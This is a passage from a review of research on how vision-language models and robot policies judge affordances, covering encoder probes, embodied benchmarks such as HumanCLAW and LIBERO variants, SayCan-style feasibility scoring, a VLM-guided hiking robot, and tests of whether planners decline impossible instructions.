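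They then trained linear probes on the image information that three small open models pass to their language component. The probes' estimates had R² values of 0.83 to 0.89, whereas none of the 12 models' answers had an R² above 0.16. Both figures depend heavily on the difference between ridges and valleys, so they are weaker evidence than they appear to be that the models hold graded information about slant and fail to express it. The study gives ridges positive slants, averaging about 34°, and valleys negative ones, averaging about −51°. Based on the study's design, we calculate that a probe that could only tell ridges from valleys, and gave the average slant for each, would have an R² of about 0.93 and a typical error of about 10°. The actual probes were off by 10 to 15°. Conversely, a model that judged steepness perfectly but guessed between ridge and valley would have an R² near zero.

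Two other results from the study are stronger evidence. A probe of Qwen2.5-VL-3B estimated a related angle with an R² of 0.99. This angle has the same range for ridges and valleys, so telling them apart would not help. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to answer the slant question with 2,000 labelled images. Its average error on new images fell from 48° to 4.7°, which is too small to come from recognising ridges and valleys alone. The image information must therefore have been good enough for graded answers, though the trained model still favoured certain values.

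The test surfaces in the slant study were upright folds rather than floors. To judge whether someone could stand on a surface, a model would also need the camera's tilt. An ordinary photograph of a hillside also contains many clues besides texture. Miki and colleagues' stair test suggests that anchoring is not inevitable in richer scenes, since the newer Gemini models estimated the heights of real steps fairly accurately. The slant study shows that a model can fail to report a surface property that its encoder represents well, but it doesn't show how often this happens when someone asks about a real slope.

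### What a probe can mistake for an affordance

The ridges and valleys are a correlated cue, something that goes along with the property of interest and is easier to detect. In photographs of doorways, passable openings may also be brighter, show more floor or have no door in them. A probe could learn any of these and get a high score for "passable". Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping everything else the same. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2026), a study of how VLMs judge depth, used images in which one object differed from several others only in depth.

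Changing the body raises a more basic difficulty. In most VLMs, the encoder processes the photograph before the model combines it with the question. If the same photograph is paired with a question about a robot 45 cm wide and then with one about a robot 65 cm wide, the encoder's activity is identical, so a probe on the encoder must give the same answer for both. The probe may detect the width of a 60 cm opening, but it can't detect whether the robot fits through it. If the model represents that relation at all, it must do so in later layers, after combining the image with the question. The encoder studies therefore test for the layout of surfaces and the functions of parts, which are components of an affordance.

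A probe may also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model. With 2,048 numbers per image and only a few hundred images, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. Testing the probe on new images guards against this, as does training the same kind of probe where the information should be missing. Zhang and colleagues did the latter in effect when they probed the encoder's first step, before any of its main layers. The R² for the related angle was only 0.03 there, so the probe's later success depended on what the encoder had calculated. More powerful probes are harder to interpret. For a depth test, Fu and colleagues trained an additional network to turn DINOv2's output into a depth map. This combination identified the nearer of two objects 88.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the VLM, but some of that advantage may come from what the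 added network learned.

The labels also determine what a probe can find. If they record the paths people would choose, a successful probe shows that the model's activity reflects those choices, which can leave out paths the scene affords. A muddy track beside a pavement affords walking, but few people would draw a path along it.

### Changing the signal

Even a well-controlled probe only shows that information is present. To find out whether a model uses it, researchers have to change the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

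Suppose a photograph shows two routes to a table, a short one through a 60 cm gap and a longer one around a sofa. Asked to choose for a robot 65 cm wide, a model picks the longer route. Suppose also that researchers have trained a probe to tell passable gaps from impassable ones for robots of various widths, using activity from the layers that combine the image and the question. The probe's weights define a direction in that activity along which the probe's score for "passable" increases. The researchers give the model the same photograph and question again, and add a small amount of this direction to its activity while it processes them.

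| What happens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model now goes through the gap, and its answers to unrelated questions stay the same | It uses this signal to choose a route |
| It says the robot fits but still takes the longer route | Its answers use the signal, but its choice of route does not |
| It also says yes to unrelated questions | The direction makes the model more agreeable |
| A random change of the same size has the same effect | The change merely disrupted the model |
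| Nothing changes | Unclear: the model may ignore the signal, or hold the same information elsewhere |

The first result would be much stronger evidence than a probe's score, because it would show that the signal helps produce a choice. The researchers should also try the reverse, lowering the signal for a robot 45 cm wide to see whether it starts to avoid a gap it could pass through. But neither result would show that the signal is accurate. A model could rely on a signal that responds to open doors in general, which would send the wide robot into a gap where it gets stuck.

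None of the studies described here carried out such an experiment on an affordance. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) masked parts of the input image to highlight the regions that the deeper layers of several VLMs attended to. This made the models' answers more accurate, which suggests that they had been underusing evidence they had already located. The result doesn't identify a signal for any particular property.

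Zhang and colleagues came closer in the slant study, where they tested the attention heads in two models' language components. These heads pass information between parts of the input, and the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its average. No single replacement stopped the anchoring. The cause may be spread over many heads, in which case removing one would make little difference. As a next step, Zhang and colleagues suggest pushing the model's activity along a learned slant direction. If the model's answers then rose and fell smoothly with the size of the push, the language component would be able to express graded slant, and the problem would be in how it picks up the information from the image.

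## Acting through a body, step by step

A model can represent the width of a gap and still steer a robot into the wall beside it. Closed-loop tests can reveal this, because each action changes the scene and the model must respond to the result. Misjudging a distance in a photograph produces one wrong answer, but in a closed-loop test the same mistake can lead to others. A model looking for a sofa may walk past it, lose sight of it and end up searching another room.

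A robot can fail these tests because it chose the wrong action or because it carried out the right one badly, and its overall success rate doesn't separate the two. Suppose one robot chooses the right action in 80% of trials and carries it out successfully in 60% of those. Another chooses the right action in only 50% of trials but carries it out successfully in 96% of those. Both succeed in 48% of trials, although the first is much better at judging what to do.

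One solution is to give every model the same reliable body, so that differences in success come from the models' decisions. *SCOPER* (2026), a benchmark built this way, adds that actions should still go wrong sometimes, because models also have to notice failures and recover from them.

### A body that cannot lose its balance

In *HumanCLAW*, Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and four universities applied this idea to a simulated human body, which VLMs controlled in half-second steps.

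1. The model receives an image from the body's own viewpoint, its instructions and a written record of its recent steps.
2. It lists the objects it can see, estimates their distances and notes whether the target is among them.
3. It keeps or revises an aim for the next few seconds, such as turning round before sitting. Then it chooses one small skill and a value for it, for example turning by 30 degrees. It can walk, step sideways or back, turn, climb or descend stairs, sit at a given height, or stop.
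4. For some skills, a short separate prompt checks the choice against the current image. Before the body walks forward, for instance, the prompt asks whether the way is clear. If the check fails, another skill replaces the chosen one.
5. A motion generator trained on recordings of people turns the skill into half a second of whole-body movement, and the simulator works out what the body touches.

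The simulator moves the body along the generated path without calculating the forces in its joints, so the body never falls over. But walls stop it, stairs support it, and it can knock over furniture. The generator is accurate for most skills. On average the body walked 97% of the requested distance and turned through 99% of the requested angle, though on stairs it reached only 74 to 79% of the requested step height.

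The task was to find an object of a given kind, go right up to it and, if it was a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it. The 1,218 episodes took place in 41 simulated houses, and 597 required sitting. A target counted as found if it filled at least 100 pixels of the image and the model mentioned seeing it. It counted as reached if the model deliberately stopped within 20 cm of it. Sitting required the hips to touch the target.

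| Model | Found | Came within 20 cm | Stopped within 20 cm | Stopped within 1 m | Sat (sitting episodes only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 | 64.9% | 44.7% | 42.4% | 52.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.1% | 35.6% | 28.7% | 33.4% | 11.1% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 58.5% | 23.6% | 21.6% | 31.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 51.0% | 34.8% | 20.9% | 24.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 27.7% | 13.9% | 15.5% | 3.4% |
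| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.8% | 17.7% | 13.5% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude-4.8 | 32.6% | 13.5% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 44.6% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 46.8% | 12.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

Recognising the target was a small part of the problem for Gemini-3.1, the best model. The target filled 100 pixels at some point in 69.9% of its episodes, and the model mentioned it in nearly all of these. In most of the others, the model never brought the target into view.

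Many more failures came after the target was in sight. Across all nine models, the model failed to reach the target in 68% of the episodes in which it found it. In 30% of these failures, the model stopped too far away and declared that it had arrived. In 20% it had arrived but kept going, and in 14% it kept trying to walk forward while an obstacle blocked it. The rest had other causes, such as turning away and losing sight of the target.

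The models reached a bed, couch or toilet 726 times and failed to sit on it in 513 of those cases (71%). In 58% of the failures, the body sat down with nothing beneath it. In 14% it sat on the wrong object or on the floor, in 9% it sat on the target and then moved off, and in 19% it never tried to sit.

The models associate couches with sitting, and they had identified the right couch, but they failed to judge whether their body could sit on it from where it was standing. A couch affords sitting to someone who is right in front of it and facing away, but not to someone a step farther away, so a model that sits on air is acting on a false affordance. Asking "Could an adult sit here?" about a photograph of a couch would not reveal this problem.

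### Missing senses and strict thresholds

Siyao and colleagues conclude that the models lack "embodied self-awareness", meaning that they lose track of where their body is and what it has just done. The failures fit this description, but unlike people, the models received no information about touch or the body's posture. A person backing towards a couch can feel it against their legs, whereas a model facing away from the couch has to remember where it was. Siyao and colleagues acknowledge that the missing information might explain why the models appear to lack this ability.

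In principle, a model could work out its position from its own commands. If it saw the couch one metre ahead and then walked 80 cm, the couch should be about 20 cm away. This works only while nothing blocks the body, and the models' bodies were touching something other than the ground in 35 to 51% of steps. After a collision, the written record still contains the command to walk forward, and the model can tell only from the next image that the command had little or no effect.

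The thresholds also affect the size of the drop between stages. A hundred pixels is a 10-by-10 patch of a 512-by-512 image, so "found" can mean a glimpse of a couch across a room, while "reached" requires stopping within 20 cm. Extending this limit to a metre raises Gemini-3.1's score by ten points but GPT-5.5's by less than two. GPT-5.5 came within 20 cm twice as often as it stopped there, so its main difficulty was stopping at the right point.

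The 20 cm limit can be too generous for sitting. The simulator measures the distance from a box around the target, so a body behind a couch can touch the box without being near the seat. If the couch stands at an angle, the corners of the box contain only floor. In some of the 726 episodes, the body may therefore have needed several more steps before it could sit.

The scores also depend heavily on the checking step. In a smaller experiment with Gemma-4-31B and 100 episodes, removing the check lowered the share of targets found only from 58% to 51%, but the share reached fell from 27% to 2%, and the model never sat. Episodes lasted 48 steps on average, down from 79, probably because the model often stopped in the wrong place. For the check, the model receives only the current image, without the long record of earlier steps. The results therefore suggest that the model could often tell it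 hadn't arrived when asked only about that, but failed to take this into account when planning.

In the same experiment, giving the model a longer written record didn't help it reach more targets, and showing it ten recent images instead of one lowered its score from 27% to 13%. The sitting scores are less informative because the published percentages imply only 53 sitting episodes, of which the best version succeeded in ten.

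The comparison includes no people steering the same body through the same interface, so we don't know how much of the task is possible without touch. It also covers only one body and includes no deliberately impossible tasks. HumanCLAW therefore shows whether a model can use an affordance that exists, but not whether it would adjust to a shorter body or refuse an impossible task.

### Newer models and simpler bodies

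Models have advanced since these nine, and *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) suggests how much this could matter. It places models in flat mazes with keys, doors, switches and misleading objects, where motor control cannot go wrong. Three models together solved 4% of their mazes (6 of 150), while two newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, solved 18% (18 of 100).

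Results are much better when the body is little more than a moving camera. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, 14 advanced models chose every movement in six tests of navigation and answering questions about a building. On samples of 100 episodes, the best models beat previously published scores and came close to or surpassed a human tester. Tests like these usually score only whether the agent gets to a place. HumanCLAW adds a body that has to fit between the furniture, turn round and sit down, and its models did worst at these tasks.

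The navigation study also found that two hand-designed systems did substantially worse with the same strong models. HumanCLAW specifies what its models describe and the order in which they reason, so its design may have limited their performance in some ways, even though the checking step helped.

A simple real robot can be used to test a model's decisions separately from motor control, without a simulator. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) connected language models to a small wheeled robot that could drive, turn, take photographs, follow a map and exchange messages with people. The models had to complete six tasks related to delivering butter in an office. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 40%, while three people controlling the robot through the same tools averaged 95%.

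This is a fairer comparison with people than HumanCLAW, since the people had the same limited information as the models. But much of the gap has little to do with affordances. For example, every model failed to notice that the recipient had moved, and most drove off before anyone confirmed taking the butter. Each model also attempted each task only five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Gemini ER 1.5, a version trained for robots, succeeded in 8, which is weak evidence that such training doesn't help.

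During testing, the model tried to take the robot down the stairs until someone told it that the robot had wheels, and then it began to avoid them. The stairs were a false affordance for that body. Llama 4 Maverick made the opposite mistake. It refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, even though its instructions described the robot. The robot's tray could carry the butter, which made this a hidden affordance. Both models seem to have started from assumptions about a human body. Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody can list every physical limit in a prompt.

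Even this robot didn't remove the confound completely. The model recognised that some stairs were dangerous and drove closer to photograph them and warn people, but it misjudged the movement and couldn't stop the robot before it went over the edge.

### Telling a learned path from a response to the scene

A VLA both chooses an action and produces the movement, so researchers can't replace its motor control without changing its decisions. But they can keep the robot the same and change the scene. If a robot arm lifts a bottle in one place but reaches for empty space after someone moves the bottle, weak motors don't explain the failure.

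Most of these tests modify LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Its standard test repeats the training tasks, with objects shifted too slightly to notice. A policy (a program that turns observations into movements) could therefore score well by repeating a path from its training data.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for direct signs of this using the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket".

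- When they put a can of soup where the dressing had been, the arm picked up the soup.
- When they took the dressing away, the arm closed its gripper on air in the usual place.
- When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm moved almost exactly as before.

Policies that scored over 90% on standard LIBERO also failed when objects were moved further. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the displacement exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units. π0.5, which was trained on more varied data, worked up to about 0.4. In one set of tasks with changed positions, it succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did. Averages can hide these failures, because many changes leave the old path usable. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026), for example, reports that π0 averaged 36.0% over five kinds of LIBERO-PRO change.

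*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for five of the policies under four of those kinds of change.

| Policy | Original | Objects added or moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Camera moved | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% | 4.1% | 1.1% | 26.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% | 37.2% | 59.7% | 81.5% |
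| π0 | 94.2% | 70.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 61.0% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 70.3% | 24.8% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 34.3% | 50.3% | 4.3% | 71.8% |

Changing the arm's starting pose is especially informative because the target stays where it was. A policy that steers towards what it sees should still reach the target, but a memorised series of movements ends up in the wrong place. The scores for added or moved objects combine two changes with different effects. Several policies lost little when extra objects appeared, but success fell sharply when the target moved.

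OpenVLA-OFT probably scored well with reworded instructions because it relied little on them. On one set of tasks, it did about as well with no instruction at all, probably because the scene alone was enough to identify the task. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and policies often still went for the soup. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes a related weakness in a VLA that moved in clearly different directions when told to go up or down. Once the researchers removed the images, the two instructions produced poorly separated movements.

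Driving models can change their stated reasons without changing their planned paths to match. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removed objects from camera images and reran three models. The models no longer mentioned the missing objects, but their planned paths did not always match the manoeuvres they described.

A policy's success rate may drop because it memorised a path or because it can't interpret an unfamiliar image, so the way it fails is better evidence than the drop itself. An arm that returns to the object's old position is doing what it learned, whereas a policy that can't interpret the image could send the arm anywhere. Even so, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) cautions that such observations don't establish memorisation as the cause.

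Finding a moved object is only part of responding to an affordance. A policy could locate the bottle and then repeat a fixed movement relative to it, without detecting whether anything is in the way. Blocking a route or altering an opening is a better test than moving the object, because it changes which movements are possible.

### Newer policies and blocked routes

Newer policies handle many of these changes better. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a policy that scored 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus, while π0.5 scored 85.7%. When the arm started in a new pose, the policy succeeded 96.2% of the time and its best competitor 89.7%, compared with 6.6% for π0 in 2025. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult.

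*LIBERO-Pro2.0*, from October 2026, is harder. It tested 17 policies with 22 kinds of change made before the robot started and 20 made while it was moving.

| Policy | Original | Changed beforehand | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 90.4% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

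The averages include changes in lighting and wording, so the results for blocked routes are more relevant here. When an obstacle appeared on the arm's route while the arm was carrying something, π0.5 completed only 21% of tasks, although the designers always left another route open. On the longest tasks, π0.5 succeeded 43% of the time and LingBot-VA 95%. When something occupied the place where an object had to go, π0.5 succeeded in 12% of the longest tasks and LingBot-VA in 93%.

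LingBot-VA learns to predict how a scene will change, which might help it plan around obstacles but can't alone explain the difference. Cosmos Policy and FastWAM also use such predictions, and they succeeded in only 10% and 45% of the longest tasks with an obstacle.

LingBot-VA also scored exactly 0% on the longest tasks when the shape of an opening or rim changed, while the other policies scored between 23% and 100%. It would be odd for a policy that avoids obstacles so reliably to fail every one of these tasks, so the zero may come from the software that connects it to the simulator. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), another robustness test, notes that such tests evaluate a policy together with this software.

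Some combined changes also need checking to make sure the tasks are still possible. When *LIBERO-Pro2.0* changed both the fit between an object and its container and an object's colour, five policies scored between 9% and 13%, though each scored at least 69% with either change alone. Solving only one of the eight tasks would give a score of 12.5%, so the policies may all have been solving the same task and failing the other seven. If so, the combined change may have made those seven impossible.

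Another experiment briefly froze the camera image just before the change. With an obstacle on the route, Cosmos Policy succeeded 50% of the time with the frozen image and 9% with the live one, while π0.5 succeeded 41% of the time with the frozen image and 21% with the live one. Seeing the obstacle seems to have disrupted these policies' movements more than it helped them avoid a collision. Some obstacles may also have been gone by the time the live image returned.

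Extra training can help. The researchers trained π0.5 on another 800 recordings of changed tasks and 800 of ordinary ones, then tested it on tasks left out of the training. Its success rate rose from 20% to 96% with obstacles on the route, but only from 8% to 21% with a changed camera position. The policy must have learned something more general than a path for each task. It may have learned to look for a free route, or only to make a detour that suits this benchmark's obstacles. Testing it with obstacles of a new shape or height would help show which.

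PASS-VLN changed the robot's width and counted stopping as correct when a gap was too narrow. The LIBERO tests keep the same arm, and apart from Zhou and colleagues' test with a missing bottle, the task can almost always be completed. Like the grasp scores, these tests reward a policy for finding an action that works but don't penalise it for attempting one that can't. Placing the same box in three positions would test whether a policy finds workable actions and avoids impossible ones. It would also separate the effect of seeing the box from the effect of the box blocking the way.

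| Position of the box | A policy that repeats its path | A policy that the sight of the box disrupts | A policy that responds to what the scene allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the usual route | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| On the usual route, with space to go around | Hits the box | Fails | Goes around |
| Closing off every route | Hits the box | Fails | Stops |

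## Whether affordance information makes goal pursuit more reliable

The main argument for giving a planner information about affordances is that a single impossible step can ruin a plan with many steps. A robot clearing a kitchen table can collect the plates perfectly and still fail if the dishwasher is already full.

A plan cannot be more likely to succeed than its least feasible step. Suppose 19 steps each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 30% of the time. If failures are independent, the plan succeeds about 25% of the time. Replacing the weak step with another 99% step raises this to about 82%. Affordance information is therefore most valuable when it reveals a weak step early enough for the planner to find another way.

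Small failure rates also compound over many steps. If a task has twenty independent steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, all twenty succeed in 67% of attempts (0.98²⁰). At 95% per step, the figure is 36%.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the robot never recovers from one. If all the failures happened in the same 5% of kitchens, perhaps because these were too dark for the camera, 95% of the plans would succeed instead of 36%. A robot that detects every failure and can retry once, with the same chance of success, would also complete 95% of plans, because each step would succeed 99.75% of the time. But retrying helps only if the result could be different. It may work for a slippery cup, but not for a plate that has to go into a full dishwasher.

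Some real robots nearly fit the assumption that a robot cannot recover from a failed step. In *HELP* (2025), a robot following a language model's plans completed 12 of 15 household tasks. Even with a perfect plan, the robot could fail to find an object, miss it or drop it, and the plan then stopped.

### Usefulness times the chance of success

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, an early and influential way to put affordances into a planner, built for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. Its language model, PaLM, received no images. If asked for help with a spill, such a model might suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the room has none or the robot can't use one. SayCan therefore restricted the model to a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge", and gave each skill two scores.

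- The usefulness score is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step, given the request and the steps so far.
- The feasibility score is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot can complete the skill from its current situation.

The feasibility score comes from a value function, which predicts how much reward a robot will earn. During training, largely in simulation, an attempt earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the predicted reward is the predicted chance of success. SayCan multiplies the two scores, carries out the skill with the highest product, adds it to the list of completed steps and repeats until the best choice is "done".

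Here is an example with invented numbers, in which someone has spilled a drink.

| Situation | Skill | Useful | Feasible | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sponge in view | Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| | Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Sponge within reach | Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| | Find a sponge | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

If SayCan chose skills by usefulness alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there. Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success makes it look for one first. But SayCan sets no minimum score, so it carries out the highest-scoring skill even when every score is tiny. It can therefore rank actions without ever identifying a request as impossible.

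Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions and had people judge whether the chosen skills would fulfill each instruction. They compared it with two other versions. One used only the usefulness score. In the other, the language model wrote a plan freely, and a program replaced each step with the most similar skill.

| Instructions | Number | Both scores | Usefulness only | Free plan |
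|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |
| Depending on the current state of the robot and room | 11 | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| Needing many steps | 15 | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| Spelling out the action | 15 | 93% | 93% | 100% |

The feasibility score cut the proportion of bad plans from 33% to 16%. It helped most when the right step depended on the current situation, such as when the robot was already holding the can it had to deliver. Affordance information ought to matter in these cases, although the difference amounts to five instructions out of 11.

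The feasibility score improved only one plan in 15 on long tasks, where the arithmetic suggests that feasibility should matter most. Most failures on these tasks occurred because the language model stopped too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects, and a feasibility score can't correct that. Across all the tests, 65% of errors came from the language model and 35% from the feasibility estimates.

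The comparison also covers only plans, because Ahn and colleagues did not run the other two versions on the robot. With both scores, the robot completed 74% of the tasks in a mock kitchen and 60% in a real one. In a separate test with drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only a third of them because its movements failed at some point in the sequence.

Most newer designs let the model see the scene. Miki and colleagues describe models that output points along a route, planners that choose from candidate actions, and vision-language-action models (VLAs). These designs need no separate estimate of whether the robot can succeed, so any judgement about feasibility has to come from the model itself.

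*ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) restores a separate check of whether an object can be used. Its simulated homes contain objects that are temporarily unavailable, such as an occupied microwave. SayCan and four other planners did much worse there than in ordinary tests. The added module compares the robot's view with two pictures of the object, one showing it available and the other unavailable. If the object seems unavailable, the module postpones the action and a language model suggests a remedy, such as waiting or cleaning something. In unfamiliar rooms, this raised success rates by up to 73% in relative terms, an increase that would turn a 10% success rate into about 17%.

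This is good evidence that a check can help with problems its designers anticipated. The researchers trained the module on the same kinds of unavailability, and it runs only for objects they know can become unavailable. Some of the cases also concern what is appropriate rather than what is possible. For example, a dirty cloth counts as unavailable for putting in a drawer, although it would fit.

### A hike without spatial judgement

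The hiking robot from the stair-height test divides the work differently, and its VLM never has to estimate a distance. Every ten seconds, the VLM receives images from the front and rear cameras and lists the items in them, with a risk between 0 and 1 for each. It also rates whether the robot can step on each item and whether the robot should prefer to walk there.

A segmentation program then finds the listed items in the image and calculates a risk for each pixel. If the risk is 0.1 for a path and 0.5 for grass, a pixel that is 80% likely to be path and 20% likely to be grass gets a risk of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. The system lays these values over a map of the ground's height, built from laser and depth measurements. One learned controller uses the combined map to steer, and another uses it to place the feet. A person chooses the overall route beforehand by clicking on a satellite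 image.

Miki and colleagues took the robot on two hikes in the Swiss Alps. Near Zermatt it covered 10.1 km, descending 1,220 m, and operated autonomously 96.7% of the time. Around the lake Seealpsee it covered 2.38 km and operated autonomously 97.5% of the time. The VLM on both hikes was an early version of GPT-4 with vision, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

The operators had to intervene five times, or about once every 2.5 km. Four interventions were due to segmentation errors.

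- The robot walked into a fence. The VLM had listed the fence as high-risk, but the segmentation program failed to find it in the image.
- At another construction site, the program couldn't tell a new path from the rocks around it, and the robot headed towards a cliff.
- The program did not separate the shallow edge of the lake from the shore.
- It lost the path on a steep, slippery slope, and the robot began exploring towards the lake.

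The fifth obstacle was a turnstile too narrow for the robot, so people carried the robot over it. None of the five interventions happened mainly because the VLM misjudged a risk.

The autonomy figures are impressive, but even a short intervention can prevent a fall that would have ended the hike. The causes of the failures are more informative than the figures. The fence accident was a failure of grounding, because the system had the right word and identified the right risk but didn't connect them with the right part of the image. The turnstile is an affordance for hikers but not for this robot, so it stopped the robot even though the robot could walk well on the ground around it.

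The robot made each hike only once, with no comparison run. In a smaller experiment, a mannequin lay across the robot's path. A system using only geometry hit it in all ten trials, while the full system avoided it in all ten. When the mannequin's posture varied, the full system brushed against it in three of ten trials. Without the VLM's risk values, the robot also crossed a railway line and reached a dead end. Much of the information the VLM provided here concerned where the robot *should* go, since the robot could physically step on the mannequin and cross the rails.

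Miki and colleagues tested what a VLM should output by comparing several kinds of output on 27 photographs in which they had marked the safe ground by hand. When the VLM gave risk labels, they replaced the robot's controllers with A*, a standard algorithm that finds the path across a map with the lowest total penalty. In other versions, the VLM wrote the path as image coordinates or chose from points marked on the photograph.

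| How the system produced the path | Share of path on safe ground | Scenes where the path ended near the goal |
|---|---|---|
| VLM labels risks, A* finds the path | 0.991 | 27 |
| Straight line to the goal | 0.900 | 27 |
| VLM chooses marked points, best version | 0.880 | 3 |
| VLM writes coordinates for an instruction | 0.714 | 5 |
| VLM writes coordinates towards a given goal | 0.670 | 3 |

The VLM's own coordinates were worse than a straight line that ignored the scene. It evidently recognised the water and the path but couldn't draw a route between them, which fits its poor performance at pointing and drawing in other tests. But the comparison favours the labels, because A* always connects the start to the goal and searches for low-risk ground. The result supports separating labelling from route planning, but it doesn't establish that the VLM had no usable information about the layout.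 The 0.991 is an average over all the paths, so it doesn't show how many stayed entirely on safe ground.

The VLM's flexible labels make the predicted risk maps more accurate. They can account for a sign that forbids stepping on one particular wooden pallet, which no fixed table can include. When the researchers replaced them with a fixed table of 55 kinds of ground and obstacle, the overlap between the predicted and actual risk maps fell from 0.83 to 0.67 in simulated scenes, and from 0.90 to 0.61 in 12 photographs containing signs.

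### What the planner has to know

One reading of these results is that reliability depends on whether the whole system detects an affordance, so a language model need not perceive it if another component does. SayCan's planner, for example, received no images of the kitchen. The hiking robot's leg controller rejects stairs that it can't climb, even if the VLM has classified them as safe. Since the newer Gemini models repeatedly accepted stairs just above a stated limit, it seems wise to leave borderline cases to the controller.

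The opposing reading is that the planner must at least identify infeasible steps, because a controller or value function only judges what the robot can do from where it is now. If a robot is asked to take a table up to the attic, lifting the table and carrying it upstairs both get high feasibility scores because the robot can do them. The robot doesn't detect that the table is too wide until it reaches the attic hatch. A planner that had compared the table with the hatch would have left the table where it was or taken its legs off first. Miki and colleagues note a similar benefit when the VLM judges stairs correctly, because the robot can then avoid them while still planning its route.

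The planner could check later steps with another component, but SayCan's value function needs an image of the robot's current surroundings, and the robot has no such image of the hatch while it is still downstairs. In most current systems, the language model has to predict the later situation. The first reading is therefore more convincing for the next movement than for a plan of 20 steps.

Knowing that a step is feasible also does not guarantee that a robot will carry it out successfully. In PASS-VLN, a wide robot still collided with things even when it was given a perfect yes-or-no signal. And a model may have the knowledge but not use it in its plan, as in HumanCLAW, where a separate checking step greatly improved the results.

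### Instructions that a robot should not follow

A planner can go wrong by accepting an impossible task (a false acceptance) or by declining a possible one (a false refusal). The largest recent test measures only false acceptances. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six VLMs 6,069 instructions, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup, with photographs of the scene. The right response was always to decline or ask for clarification. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so most often, but on only 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, did so on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%.

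Only a small part of these figures concerns affordances. Of the instructions, 50 are physically impossible, like the one with the keyboard, and another 1,067 require an ability the robot lacks, such as a sense of smell. Most of the rest are ambiguous, contradict themselves, or mention something that is absent or already done. When two objects fitted the description, the models nearly always picked one, holding back only 2.6% of the time. This is a different mistake from misjudging the size of a cup.

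Whether a planner is wrong to refuse an instruction depends on the test. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) examined 12 of the worst plans from its best planner and found both missed impossibilities and false refusals. In one false refusal, the planner couldn't tell which of two objects the user meant, and the researchers thought it should have made a reasonable guess. Yeke and colleagues would have counted that guess as a failure. Physical impossibility is a firmer standard because people can test it, for example by trying to put a keyboard in a cup.

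Adding a policy on when to decline and examples to the prompt raised the proportion of correct refusals to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The models could evidently recognise many of these problems but didn't treat refusing as an option. But the test contains no instructions that a robot should follow, so the prompt may only have made the models more cautious.

More reasoning made GPT-5.4 Mini abstain less often. The researchers suggest the extra reasoning gave the model more opportunity to invent workarounds. In a separate analysis of GPT-5.4's errors, some plans involved squeezing an object to learn something the robot had no sensor for. Others involved searching for an object that was not in the picture, which might be the right thing to do in a real home.

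Planners also seem to recognise an unsuitable kind of task more easily than a physical limit of the robot. The feasibility check in *HELP* was right 77% of the time and rejected requests to write computer code, but it accepted "fold and put away the laundry" for a robot that could handle objects only by picking them up. Software agents have a related problem. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), the best of nine models wrongly carried on with 23.5% of tasks for which an essential tool was missing.

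### Failing is not refusing

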